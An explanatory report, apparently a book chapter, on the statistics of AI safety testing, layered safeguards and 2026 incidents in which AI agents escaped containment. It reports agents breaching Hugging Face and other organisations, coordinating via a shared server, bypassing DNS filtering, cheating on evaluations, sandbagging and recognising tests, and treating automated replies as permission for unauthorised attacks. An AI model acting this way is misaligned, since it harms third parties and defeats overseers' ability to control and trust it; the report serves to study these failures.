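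In the small safety case for GPT-6 Cyber, showing that the system attempts at most 1 break-in per 10,000 tasks would take 30,000 clean tests. To show that at most 1 attempt in 100 is missed, testers would have to stage 300 realistic break-ins and see every one stopped. Testing the combined limit of one unstopped break-in per million tasks directly would take 3 million clean trials. Dividing the claim therefore saves a great deal of testing, although the chance that both bounds hold may be as low as 90%. There is no such shortcut for the claim about damage. Testers would have to observe 6 million intrusions to show by trials alone that fewer than 5 in 10 million would kill more than 50 people.

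Software engineers faced this problem in the 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. They concluded that testing could not establish such a rate. They also rejected calculating it from several separately written versions of a program, because that calculation assumes the versions fail independently, and nobody could test that assumption well enough either.

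Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the question from the observer's side. Someone who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only about an even chance of another 1,000 clean hours. One simple way to get this result is to treat every failure rate as equally likely before testing. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is then

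(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

Based on those tests alone, a system that passed 10,000 tests without a failure would have about a 1% chance of getting through a first year of a million tasks without one. Other evidence, such as a proof or a record of good design, can justify more optimism. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could justify claiming a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, examines a less demanding target. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Unlike the aviation test, this is possible in principle, but the company would probably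 change the software long before it finished, and the earlier miles would then be weaker evidence that the cars were safe.

AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, so 3 million short questions are affordable. Long tasks cost far more. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 for the model GPT-6.2 Astra to run AISI's hardest hacking test once, and 3 million runs would cost about $500 million. Someone also has to judge every answer, and at that scale the judge is usually another AI model. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

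### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A pass-or-fail count ignores near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to learn from them. A model's answer to the same question varies from one attempt to the next, so each question has an "elicitation probability", the chance that a given answer will show the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, the elicitation probability is 0.001, though a tester who asked once would almost certainly see a refusal.

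Small probabilities add up over many questions. If question i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one bad answer to n questions is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 questions at 1 in 100,000 each, this comes to about 63%.

Much of the risk often comes from the few worst questions, which a small test is unlikely to include. Jones and colleagues estimate how bad those questions would be from the worst ones in the test. They convert each question's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score increases. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate, from a test of 1,000 questions, the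 score of the worst question in 100,000.

Tests of this method on Anthropic's models used requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When forecasts based on 900 questions predicted the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the chance of at least one bad answer were less accurate. Those based on 1,000 questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The method is accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely after release, but too imprecise to show that a risk falls just below a strict limit. About a third of the forecasts for the worst question underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error.

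The forecasts assume that people's questions after release come from the same distribution as the test questions, and that nobody adapts their questions to the model's answers. An attacker's new trick falls outside that distribution. The forecasts also assume that the straight line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this only up to a thousand times the size of the test, but released models answer billions of questions.

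### When the test does not resemble use

The 3/n rule depends on the same assumption about real use, and it also requires independent trials. If the model handles every rewording of a scenario the same way, a million rewordings of 100 scenarios provide little more evidence than 100 trials.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* reports a problem that Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. The model gave such instructions when it was operating a computer's graphical interface, but rarely or never did so in text conversations. Its predecessor gave similar results when operating a graphical interface. A developer who tested either model only in text conversations could have missed the problem.

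In a paper dated 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests have a similar weakness. Business Standard describes its example of a user who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic recommends using one AI model to play the user, so the conversation can develop, and failing the tested model if it answers inappropriately at any point. This standard is more demanding because a model with a 1% chance of failing at each turn would fail about 5% of five-turn conversations, and a persistent user may make the later turns riskier than the first.

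The paper also criticises refusal rates as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score, although a person in crisis needs sympathy and directions to human help. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, quotes the company as writing that in biology and cybersecurity, "An appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal". Anthropic wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, and to report statistical uncertainty. It also wants them to check AI judges against human experts, because a judge may pass a dangerous answer that includes a warning. The choice between multiple-choice and open-ended questions can also change a score. Following this advice would bring tests closer to real use, but the range of behaviour tested would still be limited by the inventiveness of the model simulating the user.

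### A trial in a biology laboratory

Written tests of biological knowledge have a different weakness, which is that they don't measure the manual skill needed to make something in a laboratory. By 2025, frontier models were outscoring experts on several of these tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models would help beginners with laboratory work.

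The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers (automatic filters) that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received safety training but no laboratory instruction, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

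Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without it. Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

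In a later analysis of all five tasks, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The evidence therefore favours a modest benefit of uncertain size, and a very large one is unlikely for these people and models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

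AISI reported a larger effect in December 2025. According to Transformer, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as people using only the internet. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, which may explain part of the difference, but AISI also said that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

Neither result covers the models of late 2026. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports that Anthropic considered its 2025 models far from able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. In September 2026 the company said it could not give the same assurance for its current models. A trial that takes months to run and publish will often describe models that developers have already replaced.

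### Abilities that tests miss

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results published in December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol would have given a developer no sign that the next model could break in.

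The result does not show that these models can break into any well-defended company. AISI had disabled their safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. But AISI regards the result as a minimum.

In June 2026 METR had trouble getting any reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its detected rate of cheating was the highest of any public model that METR had tested in the same set-up. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

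| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given, as the estimate is far beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the work without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with weeks of skilled work when it may only have found the answer. The cheating also shows that the model can exploit flaws in a test environment, which matters for containment whatever the correct time horizon is.

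METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on evidence from outside its own test, namely other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. This assumption can fail when a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called **evaluation awareness**. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. They also found that models were less likely to act covertly against their instructions when they were aware of being tested.

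Rates like these may be too low, because researchers mostly detect awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI says evaluation awareness limits its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. In its safety overview for that model, OpenAI calls for ways to audit alignment beyond reading the model's reasoning.

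If a model only occasionally recognises that it is being tested, the 3/n bound changes little. If it recognises a fifth of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the remaining four-fifths still count, and the bound rises to 3.75/n. But if it recognises 99.9% of 3 million tests, only 3,000 count, and an apparent bound of 1 in a million is really 1 in 1,000. Recognising even a fifth of the tests could matter more than this suggests if those are mostly the tests for the gravest misconduct.

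A model could also hide its abilities by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic says a misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. To look for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, the company had an AI model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi writes that Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. He doubts this will remain true, and expects it to fail when the danger is greatest. His doubt seems justified, since more capable models are better at concealment.

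Anthropic tries to make its tests more realistic by basing them on real internal transcripts. This should make a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested, but the company admits that its methods of measuring this awareness are imperfect, so it cannot be sure how well the change has worked.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that should block such activity, and the tests touched no live systems. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions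 to limit the task to listed local systems, GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed an attack on a system not on the list. It often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

According to AISI, the main limitation of these results is that the model knew it was in a simulation. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt might behave worse than it would in real use, and one that thinks it is being tested might behave better. AISI still thinks it possible that GPT-6 Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents.

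OpenAI's own test had ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the scenarios differed and AISI's rates are for completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had a lower rate in AISI's test partly because it was less able to complete an attack. A customer who saw only OpenAI's figure could reasonably have concluded that GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits, but this was false for at least one kind of task.

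### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be safe, failing once in a million tasks, or unsafe, failing once in a thousand. If the tester runs 1,000 tasks, a safe model has a 99.9% chance of passing them all, and an unsafe one has a 36.8% chance. A clean result therefore raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to only 73%. Seeing at least one failure raises the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 99.8%, because a safe model has a 0.1% chance of failing at least once, compared with 63.2% for an unsafe one.

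Suppose there is also a 30% chance that an unsafe model would recognise the tests and behave well in all of them. A clean result then raises the probability of safety only to 64%. Further clean tests can never raise it above 77%, because they cannot distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one that recognises every test. After a failure, the probability that the model is unsafe is still 99.8%.

A failed test can mislead if the task was faulty or the model treated the situation as a game. Testers can often check for this by repeating the task with the fault removed or a more realistic setting. A developer can also act on a failure before knowing how often it would occur in use. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests.

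If a model has no failures on n test tasks, the developer can say that this version, with the same tools and instructions, probably fails on fewer than 3/n of similar tasks, provided it did not recognise the test tasks. That may justify giving the model to a small group of customers under close monitoring, whose work would supply trials from real use. The developer still cannot conclude that the model is incapable of harm, or assume that its successor will have the same failure rate.

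Training can make a clean test result even weaker evidence that a model is safe. If a developer keeps correcting a model until it passes, the model may have learned to behave well or only learned what the testers look for. METR therefore found the visible misconduct of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults. To tell whether such a model had learned to behave well, assessors would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a conventional test before release does not give them.

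## Combining safeguards, and how they failed in 2026

Even a well-tested model will sometimes fail, so developers add safeguards meant to keep a failure from becoming a disaster. **Defence in depth** means using several safeguards, so that if one fails, the others should prevent the harm, limit it, or alert someone who can intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes this approach. How much protection it gives depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons.

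### OpenAI's four layers

The Chinese news site ifeng lists the four layers in OpenAI's account. The table's last column gives an example of what each layer can miss.

| Layer | What it is meant to do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Make the model follow its instructions and safety rules | Situations unlike those in training |
| Security and sandboxing | Limit the files, tools and networks the model can reach | Harm done with access the task requires |
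| Blocking safeguards | Intercept requests or actions that may involve cyberattacks, biological weapons or unauthorised operations | Harmful requests that look ordinary |
| Monitoring and response | Notice misconduct and stop the model | Harm that happens faster than the response |

A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer in which a model's actions take effect. OpenAI limits what the model may do inside the sandbox, runs the sandbox on a virtual machine that separates it from the physical computer, and cuts off the whole cluster of computers from the internet.

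Monitoring also has several stages. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a quick automatic screen of a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer that reads the model's reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an AI investigator reconstructs the events, and people take over serious cases. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the version OpenAI described in August added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

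Not every layer helps against every hazard. Suppose an approved customer of GPT-6 Cyber falsely claims to own a hospital's servers. A well-aligned model may comply, because OpenAI trained it to help authorised customers, and a sandbox makes little difference if the customer can take the finished exploit away. Only the filters and the monitoring are left to prevent the harm. If the model itself strays from its task, a filter on customers' requests won't detect the problem, so the other layers have to provide the protection. A developer with four layers may therefore have only two or three that help against a particular hazard.

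OpenAI also relies on different safeguards at different stages. During research it cannot yet count on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees give a model wider access, OpenAI depends more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring. IT之家 reports that the company is particularly concerned at this stage about models that bypass restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. Alignment and system-level controls remain important after release, when people outside the company may also want to misuse the model.

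If a model does no harm during research, that may show only that the sandbox is strong, and most of the sandbox will be gone by the time customers use the model. The safety review before each new stage therefore needs evidence about the safeguards that stage will rely on.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same attempt with probability

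0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000. This result is the main attraction of defence in depth, because two mediocre safeguards together look like one very good one.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both. Engineers call this a **common-cause failure**. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures, 0.009 for each safeguard, are still independent. The probability that both safeguards fail is then

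0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081,

or about 1 in 925. The pair is nearly eleven times less reliable than it seemed, although neither safeguard has got any worse. More than nine in ten of the joint failures come from the shared cause.

Adding a third safeguard of the same kind hardly helps. If the shared cause defeats the third safeguard too, all three would fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in a million if their failures were fully independent. Removing shared causes helps more. If only a twentieth of the failures had a common cause instead of a tenth, two safeguards would fail together about once in 1,700 attempts.

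The difference matters most against a persistent attacker. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10% if the safeguards fail together 1 time in 10,000, and 66% if they fail together 1 time in 925. Real attackers succeed more often because they learn from their failures.

Testing each safeguard separately cannot reveal the problem. By the 3/n rule, 300 trials without a failure show that a safeguard probably fails less than once in 100 attempts, but two such results don't show how often both safeguards would fail at once. The developer would have to test them together. Even then, a pair that fails jointly once in 925 attempts has a 72% chance of completing 300 trials without doing so.

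The small safety case for GPT-6 Cyber allowed 100 attempted break-ins a year and assumed that monitoring would stop 99 of them. Its weakness is that the same cause could lead the model both to attempt a break-in and to hide it from the monitors. If that happened in a tenth of the attempts, all 10 would get through, along with about 1 of the other 90. That would make 11 intrusions a year instead of 1, or eleven times the permitted risk.

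### What AI safeguards have in common

An AI developer has reason to expect its safeguards to share causes of failure, because many of them depend on the same few things. One is the model family. In OpenAI's monitoring system, AI models review the work of AI models. If the reviewer was trained on similar data and rewards, it may have the same blind spots as the model it checks, and may accept a forbidden shortcut because it would take that shortcut itself. A monitor from another company might be more independent, though developers train on much of the same public text.

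Another is the model's written reasoning, which both alignment tests and monitors use as evidence. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that doesn't. If a model stopped writing down such intentions, it would pass more alignment tests and be harder to catch afterwards.

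A mistaken belief about a model can also cause several safeguards to fail together. A developer who underestimates a model may put it in a weak sandbox, switch off its filters and decide that it needs no monitoring. The tests of each safeguard may have been accurate, but only for a less capable model. OpenAI's failure to monitor the research model that broke into Hugging Face was a mistake of this kind.

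OpenAI has since also concluded, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), that security controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

### Evidence for each layer

The evidence on alignment comes mostly from tests, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet. The company recently compared how models behave in tests and in real use. Some models often engage in "metagaming", which means reasoning about how a test or training task works in order to score well. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that scored better in the test also tended to behave better in real use. The tests can therefore help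 a developer choose between models, but they are a poor guide to how often that model will misbehave.

Tests can also stop a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after testers found it adept at lying to users, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to balance the model's persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. If persistence makes a model both more useful and more likely to break rules, commercial pressure will tend to weaken the alignment layer.

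OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a large improvement in filters and related protections against misuse. The company tested whether automated attackers could recover a model's hidden reasoning, which a rival or criminal could use to train a copy without safeguards. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

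The improvement is impressive, but OpenAI ran the test itself. Both the model and its safeguards had changed, so the figures do not show which change was responsible. An average can also hide one attack that works much better than the rest. At a rate of 0.2%, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once, unless OpenAI noticed and closed the account first. So even a very good filter needs monitoring as well, as AISI's universal jailbreaks also suggest.

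OpenAI tested its monitoring by replaying recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today reports that the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved during internal use. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a model tried, without good reason, to get into computing jobs belonging to other employees.

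Replays are weak evidence about the next incident, because the developer already knows what happened and may have designed the monitor with it in mind. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. OpenAI has therefore proposed that the test should focus on whether people can still monitor the model before any developer crosses the first of a set of shared capability limits.

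The most useful evidence about containment comes from deliberate attempts to break it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company strengthened its isolation and used its strongest models to attack it. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks meant to be separate. It is much better for red-teamers to find such gaps than for a model in training to find them. But the results support OpenAI's admission, reported by ifeng, that even several barriers cannot guarantee that a more capable model will stay inside.

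### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviews that it uses for customers, so the blocking layer was off. Most of the attack came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had never meant to release. Nobody had shown that the prototype's alignment was good enough for use. OpenAI was relying on containment, backed by ordinary security monitoring.

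OpenAI deliberately left one opening in the containment, a shared server that supplied software the agents sometimes needed to install. The agents found previously unknown flaws in this server and used it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. This removed much of the benefit of isolating them. If each agent has to find its own way out, most may fail, but once they can share what they learn, all of them can use a way out that one agent finds.

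Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings before the breach and failed to act on others. According to the technical report, agents in training runs began leaving messages on the server in May, and by the end of the month an internal team had seen both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity, including the use of the server as a message board, to the test and advised that there was no need to stop.

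On 5 July, after the agents' activity had overwhelmed the server, a second alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. But the leaders handling the response did not realise that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

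Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's own systems, where agents had by then gained administrator control of a research cluster. Staff linked this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere.

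OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why the agents went so far. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and they turned to riskier methods as they kept trying. In an earlier training run that contributed to the prototype, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the prototype more likely to do the same in the test.

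Some agents recognised the problem. One noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but also considered the goal of solving the task. Many continued even though they already had the correct answer, because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

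Containment and the response to the alerts both failed in this incident. Alignment also failed, to the extent that anyone was relying on it. Hugging Face's defences did better. The company noticed the attack and had replaced at least two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI called, and its systems blocked some of the agents' attempts to extend their access. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

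Outsiders have checked only part of this account. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's report on the incident. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused on 7 to 13 July, which was after the earlier warnings. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, but the account of the missed alerts comes largely from OpenAI.

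### Three companies and a government portal

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

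The failure began with people, who misconfigured the test environments, though Infosecurity Magazine called it an escape from testing. Anthropic had relied on the tests being separate from real systems, but they weren't, even before the models did anything. A stronger barrier would not have helped if people had set it up wrongly too. The models then caused damage by treating real organisations as targets. The earliest of these tests took place about three months before the public learned of the breaches.

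Another incident in June came to light even later. According to Fladgate, an OpenAI agent accessed the reporting portal for Australia's Medicare statistics without permission, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed this on 23 September. The access alone does not show which layer failed. The agent may have escaped an isolated environment, which would be a failure of containment, or it may have been allowed to use the web and exceeded its permission, which would be a failure of alignment. Either way, whatever was meant to detect and report such conduct produced no public warning for three months.

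OpenAI soon disclosed more incidents, involving US federal agencies, and Google and Meta also confirmed that their containment had failed. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents performed, and the cases probably vary greatly in seriousness. But so many cases make it hard to treat the well-known incidents as isolated accidents.

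### The escape of 20 September

By September OpenAI had rebuilt much of its research infrastructure, and its training runs had safety cases. The safety case for this run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI quoted both assumptions in its incident report.

The agent's task was to identify a person from clues in a public blog post. It had only a stored copy of the web, and when its searches failed, it began to test the limits of its network access. A barrier blocked its direct attempt to contact a public chatbot, but the agent then found a gap in the DNS filtering and reached the chatbot through it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent first asked for the capital of France to test the connection, then sent 18 more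 questions. Most of these contained clues from the task, and in four it asked for more ways to reach the web.

OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm, but the run did not then stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to. OpenAI emphasises that the monitoring worked, and Business Today reports that it flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that someone began to review the alert three minutes later. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch failed and the model ran for more than two hours. According to Business Standard, the failure to stop automatically caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

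Together, these intervals mean the model may have run for up to 2 hours and 48 minutes after it got out. OpenAI had already set limits for such cases, which Help Net Security described in August. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For a likely violation of a critical boundary, the responsible teams should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI easily met the first limit but, assuming this breach counted as critical, missed the second by about two hours.

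The safety case was therefore wrong about containment and right about detection. It also lacked a third assumption it needed, that somebody or something would stop the model promptly once the monitors detected it.

Alignment training had not prevented the behaviour either. OpenAI said that its scoring already penalised what the agent did. The company halted work on its most capable models more widely, then decided not to resume training that model. A penalty makes an action less likely in future, but it does not undo what the agent has already done, and an agent struggling with a task may still try it.

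OpenAI has since added two independent controls, either of which would have blocked this route. It has also changed how it stops a model. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job must now get permission from the Control Room, OpenAI's central shutdown system, whenever it needs output from a model. The system stops a job by refusing permission. If the Control Room breaks down, all jobs lose permission, so the models stop.

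This corrects the weakness of September, when the automatic stop failed and the model kept running. It does not help if the monitor misses the misconduct, or if a person receives an alert and decides no action is needed. Central control makes it easier to stop everything, but because all research jobs depend on the same system, an error that made it wrongly grant permission could affect every one of them.

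### Limited damage or unexpected failure

These incidents can be read as evidence that defence in depth worked. In September a model got through one barrier, but monitoring caught it within 15 minutes, and it did nothing more serious than question a chatbot. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. In July most of the usual layers were switched off, so the attack on Hugging Face did not test the protections around released models. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the system-level guardrails it uses for customers would have identified the activity as unsafe.

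The other reading is that the layers failed in ways nobody had thought to include in a safety case. OpenAI had not expected agents to turn a software server into a message board, or to build on one another's discoveries across separate tests. Its September safety case also had not allowed for the automatic stop failing and staff then being unsure what to do. In California's lawsuit, according to ITPro, the state's attorney general accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If that allegation is true, the culture would be a shared cause of failure in several layers, since a hurried company may accept weaker isolation, fewer checks on its training tasks and quicker decisions to resume.

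The favourable reading fits September better than July. In September the monitoring worked as the safety case required, and the model's access was narrow. In July, agents had extensive control of another company's servers without OpenAI knowing. The damage stayed limited partly because the agents were looking for answers to a test. If they had tried to destroy data, none of OpenAI's safeguards would have stopped them in time. The limited damage therefore gives little reason for confidence, since future agents may have other aims.

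Nobody could have predicted the exact flaws behind these failures, but configuration errors, shared passwords and staff who misjudge an alarm are familiar problems in computer security. Developers can allow for such flaws in a safety case without listing them all, by assuming that any single barrier will fail and working out what would happen next. OpenAI did this in part in September, when it assumed that the monitors would catch whatever got past the barriers, but it did not consider what would happen if the monitors failed too.

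The replay of the Hugging Face incident also measured only how soon the new system would raise an alert. In the real incident, people received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and both times wrongly judged that testing could continue or resume. An alert 30 hours before the breach would have prevented it only if someone had then stopped the agents.

A developer could measure the whole sequence with unannounced drills. Testers would stage an escape and record the time until the model stopped producing output, including the time people took to decide. By the 3/n rule, about 300 successful drills in a row would show with 95% confidence that the response fails less than 1% of the time. A large company could run that many, though staged escapes may be easier to recognise than real ones. The drills would also test the automatic stop and the people on duty together, so the results would include cases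 in which one failure causes the other, as happened on 20 September.

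## Preparing society against attacks carried out with AI

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its filters, monitoring and account bans stop working. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), that loss is permanent, because anyone can copy the model and run it where nobody is watching. A developer can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often undo that training easily, and they may be able to get past refusals without undoing it. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

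Some attackers already keep their use of AI out of sight of the commercial AI companies by running models themselves. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă* reports Google's finding that a spy group which had attacked several American hospitals installed a model directly on the computers it had broken into.

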